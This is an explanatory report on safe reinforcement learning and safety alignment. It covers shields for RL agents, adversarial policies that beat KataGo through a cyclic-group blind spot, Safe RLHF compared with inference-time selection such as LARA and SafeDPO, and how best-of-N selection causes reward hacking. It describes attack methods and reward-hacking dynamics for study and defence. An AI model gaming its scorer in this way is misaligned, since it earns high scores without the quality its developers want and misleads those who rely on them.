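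Studies still disagree on whether training behind the shield improves performance with the shield on. It greatly improved the cruise control but made no clear difference in Snake. One possible reason is that the policy and the shield conflict more often in cruise control. The best position for the car is right at the edge of the safe region, and in the comparison above, the agent trained without the shield had only a small penalty for crashing. The unshielded snake lost 100 points for every defeat and had already learned to avoid most collisions, so the shield had little left to correct. The size of the penalty probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to 1,000 and found that agents trained behind the shield did better overall.

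### New tools and adaptive shields

Until recently, adding a shield to a training program took expertise in formal verification and a lot of custom code. Pranger and Könighofer's Python library, TempestPy, calculates the risks and applies the shield through the programming interface that most reinforcement-learning software already uses. They tested it on a grid with slippery tiles next to lava. An agent without a shield earned a reasonable reward but slipped into the lava throughout training, while agents with shields set to thresholds of 1% and 0.1% rarely did. Users still have to write the model, except for the grid worlds that come with the library. They also have to write a function that matches the agent's observations to the model's states. The library stores every state separately, which restricts it to small environments.

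*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) reduces what developers have to know in advance. The program starts with a map of which states can follow which, but not how likely each transition is. Every 1,000 episodes, it estimates a range for each probability from the agent's experience and recalculates the shield. If the estimated risk of an action is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic shield allows it.

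A robust shield can prevent the agent from gathering the data that would correct the shield, much as C-MCTS never corrects a cost that its critic overestimates. If the agent has rarely tried an action, the range is wide, so the shield blocks the action and the range stays wide. The researchers therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and choose at random from all the actions, and they accept some accidents during training as a result.

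In one of the five environments, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into it. Without a shield, the agent's final policy was unsafe in 99% of episodes, even though training had penalised crashes. With the adaptive shield, it was unsafe in about 4%, close to the 4.5% for a shield calculated from the true probabilities, but the agent earned less than half as much reward. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a risky one that offers more reward, each 100 steps long. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shielded agent took the risky road and its final policy was unsafe in 40% of episodes, the same as with no shield. With a look-ahead of 100 steps, it took the safe road and had no violations.

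Other recent methods also replace a given model with data, but their guarantees are weaker or more conditional. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) calculates shields from sampled transitions. These shields are safe with high confidence rather than with certainty, and the agents earn more reward as the number of samples grows. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned critic, and its theoretical results mainly cover deterministic environments.

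### Errors in the model or the rule

How accurate a model has to be depends on the type of guarantee. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield needs no probabilities to enforce a complete ban on certain states. The model may include transitions that never happen, but it must not leave out any that do. The windless simulator in Safe Gridworld leaves some out, so a shield calculated from it would not keep the agent safe. A model that included wind as a possibility would be enough, even if its probability of wind were wrong. A shield with a risk threshold also needs accurate probabilities, or ranges that contain the true ones.

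Developers sometimes give up a proof of safety to save computation. For a task where an agent must keep a ball bouncing, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues needed 41 hours to calculate a provably safe shield. They built an approximate one in 19 minutes by simulating the ball from a sample of starting points, and an agent that chose its actions at random behind this shield had no accident in a million episodes. A shield built with a coarser model and fewer starting points allowed an unsafe run in the same test.

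Even with a perfect model, a shield enforces only the rule its developers wrote. The Snake shield prevented collisions, but its rule did not cover losing the race for apples. With a strict risk limit, the shield kept the snake away from any apple that carried a slight risk of collision, which gave the opponent time to finish its own apples and win.

Shperberg and colleagues address the case where developers cannot list the dangerous actions in advance. Their shield starts as an empty list and blocks any action that has already caused a catastrophe in the same state. Several agents can share the list, so that none repeats another's mistake. But each catastrophe has to happen once before the shield can prevent it, and someone has to identify the action that caused it, which may have come many steps earlier.

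## Deeper search against a trained-in weakness in Go programs

A shield or a planner can fail because its model of the environment is wrong. A Go program can simulate the game exactly from the rules and try every legal move, so if it still chooses a bad move after a long search, the likely cause is the network that guides the search.

KataGo, an open-source Go program created by David Wu, plays far better than any human, but its network misjudges a type of position that amateurs handle easily. Researchers have measured how often it loses because of this, with the amount of search ranging from none to ten million simulated positions per move.

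These experiments test whether search corrects a flaw that training left in the network's weights and that rarely shows until an attacker brings it out. A developer also needs to know whether search corrects an unsafe tendency. The experiments do not test a safety constraint directly, because losing a game of Go is harmless.

### How the network guides the search

KataGo's network takes a board position and has two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates each player's chance of winning. KataGo's version of MCTS uses the value head to rate each new position, whereas a simpler planner would play on from there. Each pass down the tree is called a visit and usually adds one position, so a program set to 4,096 visits examines about that many positions before every move.

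At KataGo's own turns, according to Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the search follows the move *c* with the highest value of

V(c) + α P(c) √N / (1 + n(c))

Here V is the average rating of the positions examined so far after that move, P is the policy head's probability for the move, n(c) is the number of visits to it, N is the total number of visits to all available moves, and α sets how much to explore. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side.

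Suppose KataGo has two candidate moves, one that loses a large group of stones and one that saves it. The policy head gives the losing move a probability of 99% and the saving move 1%, and the value head rates them at 0.99 and 0.98. With α = 1, the search gives the saving move about 24 of its first 4,096 visits. More visits help only once the tree below the losing move includes positions that the value head correctly rates as bad for KataGo. The search is slow to reach these positions because it also uses the network to predict the opponent's replies, and the network underrates the ones that lead to the capture.

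The problem positions involve cyclic groups. In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures it by occupying every empty point next to it. A cyclic group closes into a loop around some of the opponent's stones. KataGo's network tends to treat such a group as safe while the opponent is surrounding it from outside. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread begun by RobertJasiek in 2023, Wu described editing many such positions one stone at a time. The large error appeared only when a new connection closed the loop. Wu had found the same error in the Go programs Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Wu suggested, while calling the explanation unproven, that these networks learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on a loop, because their convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring points.

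Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo normally corrects its network by playing against itself and learning from what its search finds. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 summary of later experiments, Wu noted that cyclic groups are rare in self-play, so this process produces too little data for the network to learn them well.

### Attacking a program that searches

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo, the victim. The adversary could run the victim's network on any position but could not read its weights. In its own search, the adversary predicted the victim's replies by sampling from the victim's policy head.

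Their first adversary exploited a different flaw. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, ending the game with more points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but could not exploit the program when it searched with 32 or more visits. The adversary's reply ends the game, and the rules then give the exact score, so even a small search can find the mistake.

The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, and trained a new adversary, which found the cyclic weakness. Using 600 visits per move, this adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman at a little over 128 visits. The adversary itself loses to amateurs.

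Much deeper search helped only partly. Without the passing rule, KataGo lost 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the gap between them could be due to chance, but the overall decline in losses is clear. At ten million visits, each move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

Part of this improvement may come from the adversary's errors. The adversary assumes that the victim plays without search, and this assumption becomes less accurate as the victim searches more. When the researchers let an earlier version of the adversary simulate the victim's search exactly, it won every game in the range they tested. That simulation takes too much computation at high visit counts.

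To separate the two effects, a Go expert among the researchers took ten games that KataGo had lost to the earlier adversary at 1,600 visits. In each, the expert found the last position from which KataGo could still win, and the researchers reran the search from there with more visits. KataGo chose a winning move in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000. Search therefore corrected some of the network's mistakes and did not only confuse the attacker.

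The fully trained adversary had practised against victims with up to 131,072 visits, and it set deeper traps. In a sample of the games that KataGo lost at 1,600 visits, its last chance to win came on average 6.4 moves before the capture, compared with 8.4 moves in games that it lost to this stronger adversary at ten million visits. If each turn offered five plausible moves, two extra moves would mean 25 times as many sequences to check. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits and gave it a billion visits to find a winning move. It chose a losing move in all five.

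### Training against the attack

In December 2022, Wu began adding cyclic positions to KataGo's training. At first, 0.08% of self-play games started from these positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. This is a form of adversarial training, or training a system on the inputs an attacker uses against it. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

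In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) repeated this test on later networks and tried two more defences. KataGo's own adversarial training again stopped the original attack completely, but retraining the adversary raised its win rate from 0% to 92% with 8% as much compute as the defence. The retrained adversary still relied on cyclic groups, arranged slightly differently.

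The second defence trained the victim and the adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and the adversary then trained against the improved victim. The final adversary won 42% of games even when the final victim used 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained without access to the victims from earlier rounds, won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits.

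The table gives the win rates at different search depths, with each attacker's total training compute as a percentage of the defender's.

| Network under attack | Attacker | Attacker's compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic adversary | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic adversary | 13% | 47% at 4,096, 17.5% at 100,000 |
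| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic adversary | 13% | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" adversary | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic adversary | 9% | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 |
| Victim after nine rounds | Final adversary | 26% | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 |
| Victim after nine rounds | Separate cyclic adversary | 5% | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 |
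| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic adversary | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

Wang and colleagues estimated that the original attack took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The table lists 10% because it uses a later, higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

These percentages understate how much compute the attacks took relative to the defensive work alone, because most of the defender's compute went into learning Go. The nine rounds added about 6,600 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) to a network that had already taken about 21,700. The separate adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, which is 5% of the defender's total but 21% of what the nine rounds added. Over those rounds, training adversaries to find attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the victims.

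Adversarial training on this scale weakened ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original 2022 network beat the victim from the ninth round 66% of the time. Wu had used a much smaller share of adversarial games to preserve KataGo's strength.

The last defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which any point on the board can directly influence any other. If the weakness came from local processing, this change should have removed it. The researchers trained a transformer from scratch and estimate that it matched top human players at 32,768 visits. The original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Training the transformer took only 563 GPU-days, and the adversary's further training used about 70% as much compute, not counting what was used to train the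 original adversary.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* therefore rules out convolution as the only cause of the weakness, though the type of network may still affect its severity. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a network with both convolutional and transformer layers on human games. Starting from 24 openings that already contained a circular pattern, the original adversary won 24% of its games against this network, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional network that they had trained on the same data. They did not retrain the adversary against the new network, although retraining had defeated the other defences.

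### How training and search worked together

Neither adversarial training nor search was enough alone, even against attacks the victim had already faced. During the nine rounds, the victims stayed vulnerable to known adversaries at very low visit counts, when they played almost directly from the policy head. With 16 or more visits, each victim usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. With 256 visits, it quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary.

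A comment by Wu from early 2023 suggests why. After the first months of adversarial training, KataGo's network had improved most in positions a few moves before the capture, and Wu expected the improvement to spread gradually to earlier positions. Until it does, the network still picks bad moves when the capture is many moves away. But a short search can reach a position that the value head now evaluates correctly, and the program can then change its move. On this account, training reduces how deeply KataGo needs to search, which would explain why 16 visits could be enough after training when ten million were not before.

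The same combination worked against some new attacks. The separate adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the nine-round victim increased its search from 512 visits to 4,096. The adversary kept training against the deeper search but stopped improving. Deeper search helped much less against the final adversary, which had taken about five times as much compute to train. Its win rate fell only from 59% to 42% when the victim searched 16 times as many positions.

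Tseng and colleagues define inference-compute robustness as how quickly a program's results against an attacker improve as it searches more. For comparison, they measured how quickly a program improves against a copy of itself whose search is fixed. The defended programs all improved more slowly against their strongest adversaries than against such a copy.

The "gift" adversary in the table exploited a separate blind spot. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This adversary's win rate fell faster with deeper search than those of the cyclic adversaries. In the comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu attributes this to the mistake taking only two or three moves to play out. Search seems to correct a flaw in the network when the consequences appear within a few moves, so an attacker who can retrain will look for flaws whose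 consequences appear later.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has started to adopt transformer networks since these experiments. According to its training site, the first official release with them came in July 2026. Self-play began to switch to them in late August, and by mid-September the highest-rated network was a transformer. The developers describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones.

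Those ratings are weak evidence of how well a network handles cyclic groups, because they come from games between KataGo networks, where such groups rarely appear. The 2022 network also had a superhuman rating, yet it lost to an adversary that amateurs could beat. The vision transformer experiment gives some reason to doubt that the new design removes the weakness by itself, although that network had far less training and none on cyclic positions.

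In *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, a Go Magic interview given after the two studies, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge, because its training includes many more examples of them. Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Cyclic groups vary in size, in the number of empty points around them and in how they interact with neighbouring groups, in too many combinations for examples to cover. A person can often learn the idea from a few cases, whereas the network needs examples of nearly every variation. No one appears to have published a test of the 2026 networks against a newly trained adversary, the kind of attack that broke each of KataGo's earlier defences.

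## One safety limit applied by selection and by fine-tuning

KataGo's developers trained it to win, with no safety limit. Researchers have imposed the same safety limit on language models both by fine-tuning and by selecting among answers, which allows a more direct comparison. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes a model's weights to meet the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula but leaves the weights unchanged. Its method, LARA, changes the score used to choose among the model's answers.

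### Separate scores for help and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then fine-tunes the policy to earn a high reward. A single score has to cover both usefulness and safety. Dai and colleagues instead asked crowdworkers to rank each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and to label each answer safe or unsafe. They trained a reward model *r* on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model *c* on the harmlessness rankings. Rankings determine only the differences between scores, so they used the safety labels to set a zero point, with harmful answers meant to have a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost.

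They first wrote the limit as a ban on any answer with a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for all possible answers, so they relaxed it to a limit on average cost and enforced it with the kind of adjustable penalty λ described earlier. They applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of its answers to the test prompts harmful before training and 2.45% afterwards.

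### The distribution that both methods aim for

Chittepu and colleagues write the shared objective as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)  subject to  E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is a complete answer and τ is the limit on average cost. The reference policy π_ref is the model before safety training. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities differ from the reference policy's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. Without the penalty, training could push the policy towards strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

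The limit can be turned into a penalty by subtracting λ(c − τ) from the reward. For a fixed λ, the part that matters is the net score r_λ = r − λc. Take one prompt, and let p(y) be the probability that the reference policy gives an answer and q(y) the probability under the new policy. The new policy should maximise

Σ q(y) r_λ(y) − β Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) )

Now define a distribution that multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the net score:

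π_λ(y) = p(y) exp( r_λ(y) / β ) / Z

Z is the sum of p(y) exp(r_λ(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r_λ(y) = β ln(π_λ(y)/p(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the expression above reduces it to

β ln Z − β KL(q ‖ π_λ)

The first term does not depend on *q*. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible policy is π_λ. This tilted distribution is the reference policy reweighted towards answers with a high net score.

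Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A is the most useful but is harmful (r = 2, c = 3), B is fairly useful and safe (r = 1, c = −1), and C is a flat refusal (r = 0, c = −2). The reference policy gives A with probability 50%, B with 30% and C with 20%, and β = 1.

| λ | Net score of A, B, C | Highest net score | Tilted probability of A, B, C | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1, 0 | A | 78%, 17%, 4% | 2.10 |
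| 0.6 | 0.2, 1.6, 1.2 | B | 22%, 54%, 24% | −0.36 |
| 2 | −4, 3, 4 | C | under 1%, 36%, 64% | −1.64 |

With λ = 0, the harmful answer becomes more likely than under the reference policy. Optimising for helpfulness alone therefore amplifies an unsafe tendency, whether by fine-tuning or by selection.

### Finding the price of harm

λ acts as a price, the amount of reward that one extra unit of harm must bring to be worth accepting. Answer A offers one more unit of reward than B but costs four more units of harm, so it wins only if λ is below 0.25. C beats B once λ is above 1.

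The right λ is the one at which the average cost just meets the limit. A binary search can find this value because raising λ never increases the average cost of the tilted distribution. LARA first samples the reference policy's answers to a set of calibration prompts. For each trial value of λ, it weights those answers by exp(r_λ/β) and calculates their average cost. If the cost is above the limit, the search moves to a higher λ, and otherwise to a lower one, halving the range each time. In the example, with a limit of zero and a range from 0 to 2, the first trial (λ = 1) gives an average cost of −1.19, so this λ is stricter than necessary. The second (λ = 0.5) gives 0.02, slightly over the limit, and the search settles just above 0.5.

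Chittepu and colleagues calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, they varied the limit and then measured the average cost of the answers that LARA selected:

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4 | 0.6 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.7 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5 | none works | not achievable |

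The price rises steeply as the limit approaches the lowest cost that selection can reach.

### Changing the weights or drawing more samples

Fine-tuning and best-of-N both approximate the tilted distribution. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the policy resembles that distribution, after which a single draw is enough. Best-of-N leaves the reference policy unchanged, draws N complete answers and returns the one with the highest net score.

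Best-of-N can only return an answer it has drawn. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N. This bound is about 2.0 for 20 samples and only 5.9 for 1,000. Drawing more samples also gives the search more chances to find answers that the scorer misjudges.

Best-of-N also matches the tilted distribution only loosely. In the example with λ = 0.6, best-of-20 returns B more than 99.9% of the time, while the tilted distribution gives B a probability of 54%. LARA therefore calculates λ for a gentler rule than best-of-N applies.

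Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, calculated λ from the reference policy's answers, 128 to each of 1,000 prompts, and then used it to fine-tune the model. Reweighting these answers predicted the fine-tuned models' safety gains well over a range of λ. However, they used the same cost model to set λ and to measure the gains, which limits what the test can show about safety itself. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, retrained the models with Huang and colleagues' public code and scored them with a different cost model. For λ between 0.1 and 2, only 40% to 50% of the answers were safe, compared with 45% for Kim and colleagues' own baseline without safety training.

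SafeDPO returns to the original ban on unsafe answers. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Before training, SafeDPO swaps the two answers if only the preferred one is unsafe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. The ideal result is a distribution tilted by reward alone, with every unsafe answer removed. In the example, it would produce B 80% of the time, C 20% and A never. A high λ instead favours C over B, even though both are safe.

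Kim and colleagues used XSTest to compare this ban with Safe RLHF's average limit. The benchmark has 250 harmless prompts, some of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. SafeDPO gave no unsafe answers but fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts. Safe RLHF refused 3.2% of the harmless prompts but answered 15.5% of the unsafe ones unsafely. Training took 23 minutes for SafeDPO and almost ten hours for Safe RLHF, including the time to train its two scorers.

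### Results on small Llama and Qwen models

Chittepu and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset of answers with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. Best-of-N generated 20 answers per request and scored each with both models, for a total of 40 scores. They tested Llama on 1,024 BeaverTails prompts and Qwen on 256.

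As the theory predicts, best-of-N on both models exceeded the cost limit when λ was below the calibrated value and lost helpfulness unnecessarily when λ was above it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern.

A separate pair of learned reward and cost models, which Dai and colleagues had released, then rated the Llama answers, as did OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which gave scores from 1 to 10. Safe RLHF had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness under both evaluations. According to the learned models, best-of-N with the calibrated λ was more helpful than SafeDPO and competitive on harmlessness. With λ = 0 its answers were highly harmful, and with λ = 2 it lost helpfulness for little gain in safety. GPT-4o-mini rated the fine-tuned models above the test-time methods overall, although best-of-N came close to SafeDPO. Its ratings of best-of-N hardly changed with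 λ.

### Why the judges disagreed

Chittepu and colleagues attribute the difference to how GPT-4o-mini rates answers. Across all methods and values of λ, its helpfulness and harmlessness scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. If a judge merges the two qualities into one impression, its scores will barely show when a method trades one for the other. The researchers therefore recommend the learned models for measuring the trade-off.

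Kim and colleagues' data support the first part of this explanation. In one of their examples, GPT-4 rated a detailed list of scams 1 out of 10 for helpfulness, and gave 8 to an answer that advised against scams and suggested legal ways to earn money. Across eight models, their average scores have a correlation of 0.99 when GPT-4 does the scoring and −0.41 when the scores come from the learned models that Chittepu and colleagues also used. Eight averages are a small sample, but the difference is large.

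But merging the two qualities does not fully explain the result. GPT-4o-mini gave higher harmlessness scores as λ rose for the three token-level methods in the same experiment, so it could detect the effect of λ there. One possible reason is that λ had little effect in best-of-N. On the cost model used for selection, the average fell only from −3.50 at λ = 0 to −4.13 at λ = 0.6. Another is that a higher λ selected answers that score better on learned cost models but are hardly any safer. The judge shared an advantage with the selector here, since Dai and colleagues labelled their data by the same method as BeaverTails.

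Kim and colleagues show that such a relationship can reverse the ranking of two methods. When they used scorers nearly identical to those that had trained Safe RLHF, Safe RLHF scored 11.8 for harmlessness and SafeDPO scored 7.7. With the more independent learned models, Safe RLHF scored 3.6 and SafeDPO scored 6.0.

Human ratings also cast doubt on whether the learned models measure helpfulness alone. When Kim and colleagues told five annotators to ignore safety in rating helpfulness, the annotators rated 87% of the answers from the model without safety training as helpful, compared with about 50% for both Safe RLHF and SafeDPO. GPT-4 and the learned reward model had both ranked the model without safety training last. The original dataset often labels an answer as helpful when it steers the user away from harm, so a reward model trained on those labels also learns some safety. A low correlation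 between two scores does not show that either one measures the quality it is named for.

A fairer comparison of helpfulness uses only prompts that both systems answer safely. When Kim and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1 as the judge, it preferred SafeDPO's answer to Safe RLHF's in 60% of cases. The evidence doesn't show how best-of-N ranks against SafeDPO, but Safe RLHF's lead in the Llama experiment holds under both judges.

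### Steering one token at a time

Chittepu and colleagues also used LARA's net score in token-level guided decoding, which steers an answer while the model is writing it. At each step, the program considers the 50 most likely next tokens and gives each the score

ln π_ref(token | text so far) + w × score(text so far + token)

where *w* sets the strength of the guidance. It then samples a token, with higher-scoring tokens more likely.

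Following the tilted distribution exactly would require an average of exp(r_λ/β) over every possible way to complete the answer after each token. There are far too many completions to calculate this, so the methods use approximations:

- ARGS applies a reward model trained on complete answers to unfinished ones, which it has not learned to judge.
- PARGS trains a reward model on unfinished answers, but assumes that each fragment deserves the same label as the complete answer. A harmful answer and a safe one may both begin with "There are several ways to", so the same words can receive opposite labels.
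- CD-Q trains a network to predict the final score that a fragment is likely to lead to, much as the safety critic in C-MCTS predicts future cost.

According to the learned judges, all three made the Llama model more harmless but less helpful than with no guidance. CD-Q was the most harmless of the three, and GPT-4o-mini also rated it best. This ranking is consistent with the quality of the approximations. Best-of-N avoids the problem because it scores only complete answers, which its reward and cost models learned to judge.

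The comparison may understate what guided decoding can do. The researchers used the same strength, w = 2, for all three methods, and wrote their own CD-Q because no public version existed. LARA's calibrated λ is also only a heuristic for these methods, since they do not sample from the distribution the search calculates it for.

### Severe harm behind a safe average

In the worked example, λ = 0.5 brings the average cost to almost zero, yet the tilted distribution still gives the harmful answer A 30% of the time. The negative costs of B and C offset A's cost of 3, a problem that Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. A limit of zero is therefore not a ban here, although it was one for the warehouse robot, whose costs could not be negative.

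Safe RLHF does not guarantee that even the average cost stays within the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. The paper's method adds a probabilistic guarantee, but only for average cost.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions of cost instead. Its fine-tuning method, RAD, ranks the new policy's answers and the reference policy's answers separately by cost, and rewards the new policy for having lower costs at the same ranks. Developers can give the worst ranks extra weight. One version counts only the worst answers, like the conditional value at risk described earlier. On Qwen-2.5-3B, 97% of its answers were safe according to the cost model, compared with 93% for Safe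 RLHF. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, but its worst answers had lower costs, an improvement that average cost does not show.

The researchers then tested the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the harmfulness of RAD's answers with Safe RLHF's. The version of RAD that gives gradually more weight to higher costs improved most clearly on Safe RLHF, with less harmful answers on 30% of prompts, more harmful answers on 21%, and ties on the rest. The version that counts only the worst answers did better on 29% and worse on 25%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. The version that weights all ranks equally did slightly worse than Safe RLHF overall, winning 38% of comparisons and losing 40%.

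RAD's constraint also has a gap, because it adds up the improvements at ranks where the new policy is better but does not subtract the losses where it is worse. It therefore guarantees lower risk only if those losses disappear, which the researchers say typically happens near the end of training. RAD constrains the distribution of answers, so enforcing a budget on every run requires a different kind of method.

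### When the prompts change

A harm penalty weight λ that suits one set of prompts can be too low for another. Suppose attackers find prompts to which the reference policy gives answer A 90% of the time, B 7% and C 3%, with the same scores as before. At λ = 0.5, the tilted distribution now gives the harmful answer 79% of the time, and the average harm score rises from about zero to 2.1. Bringing it back to zero would require a λ of about 1.0, which would cut the average reward on ordinary prompts from 1.1 to 0.7.

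Chittepu and colleagues took LARA's calibration prompts from the BeaverTails training set and the test prompts from the same dataset, so their results do not show how λ performs on very different prompts. To allow for chance differences between samples of similar prompts, they resampled the calibration data 10,000 times, recalculated λ each time and used a value near the top of the resulting range. However, resampling cannot add kinds of prompt that the calibration set lacks.

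They also prove that the calibrated λ approaches the ideal value as the numbers of prompts and answers grow, provided the calibration prompts are representative of those in use. With 20 answers per prompt, the error bound is too loose to be useful. Even if every net score lies between −2β and 2β, it allows the estimated average cost to be off by more than 300 times the largest possible cost. The experiments are much better evidence that the calibration works on familiar prompts, because the measured costs stayed within 0.15 of the limit whenever λ was above zero.

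A policy trained with Safe RLHF has the same weakness, because its λ also depends on the prompts used in training. LARA is easier to correct. Once developers have generated and scored answers to the new prompts, all 10,000 recalculations take about two minutes, whereas a fine-tuned policy has to be trained again. In both cases, the cost model must still detect the new kind of harm.

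## When selection among many samples finds the scorer's mistakes

The safety of best-of-N depends on which responses the scorer rates highest, so drawing more samples can make the result either safer or more dangerous.

If the scorer ranks every safe answer above every unsafe one, best-of-N fails only when all N samples are unsafe. For the earlier policy, which answers a certain request unsafely nine times in ten, the chance of that is 0.9ᴺ, which falls from 43% for eight samples to 18.5% for 16 and 0.12% for 64.

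Now suppose that only 1% of the answers are unsafe, but the scorer wrongly gives them the top score. Best-of-N then returns an unsafe answer whenever at least one appears among the N samples, which has probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ. Although the policy's weights don't change, the chance of an unsafe answer rises from 1% for a single draw to 14.9% for 16 samples and 63.4% for 100.

Both effects can occur on the same request. Let 10% of the answers be safe, 89% unsafe with scores below the safe ones, and 1% unsafe with the top score:

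| Samples | Chance of drawing an overrated answer | Chance that all samples are ordinary unsafe answers | Chance of delivering an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 89.0% | 90.0% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 15.5% | 30.4% |
| 23 | 20.6% | 6.9% | 27.5% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 0.1% | 47.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | under 0.1% | 63.4% |

Searching over more samples lowers the unsafe share until N reaches 23, then raises it. With this scorer, no choice of N brings the unsafe share below 27.5%.

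### The rise and fall of true quality

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses how selection causes it. The paper distinguishes the proxy reward, the score used to select, from the true reward, the quality developers actually want. Hacking occurs when stronger selection keeps raising the average proxy reward while the average true reward falls.

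Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the analysis can replace each score with its percentile *u*, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The chance that all N draws fall below *u* is uᴺ, which gives the best draw a probability density of N uᴺ⁻¹. If r(u) is the average true reward of answers at percentile *u*, the average true reward of best-of-N is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ r(u) N uᴺ⁻¹ du

For example, let r(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰, so that the true reward follows the score closely up to about the 95th percentile and falls to zero at the very top. The integral is then N/(N + 1) − N/(N + 100). The average true reward is 0.49 for a single draw, 0.82 for best-of-10, 0.49 again for best-of-100, and 0.09 for best-of-1,000. The average percentile of the selected answer rises throughout, from 0.5 to 0.999, so a developer who watched only the scores would see steady progress.

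Khalaf and colleagues describe four patterns, which depend on the slope of r(u) at the two ends of the scale. If the true reward rises with the score at both ends, more selection always helps. If it falls at both ends, any selection does harm. If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, quality improves and then declines as selection increases. If it falls at the bottom and rises at the top, quality declines and then improves, a pattern they call reward grokking.

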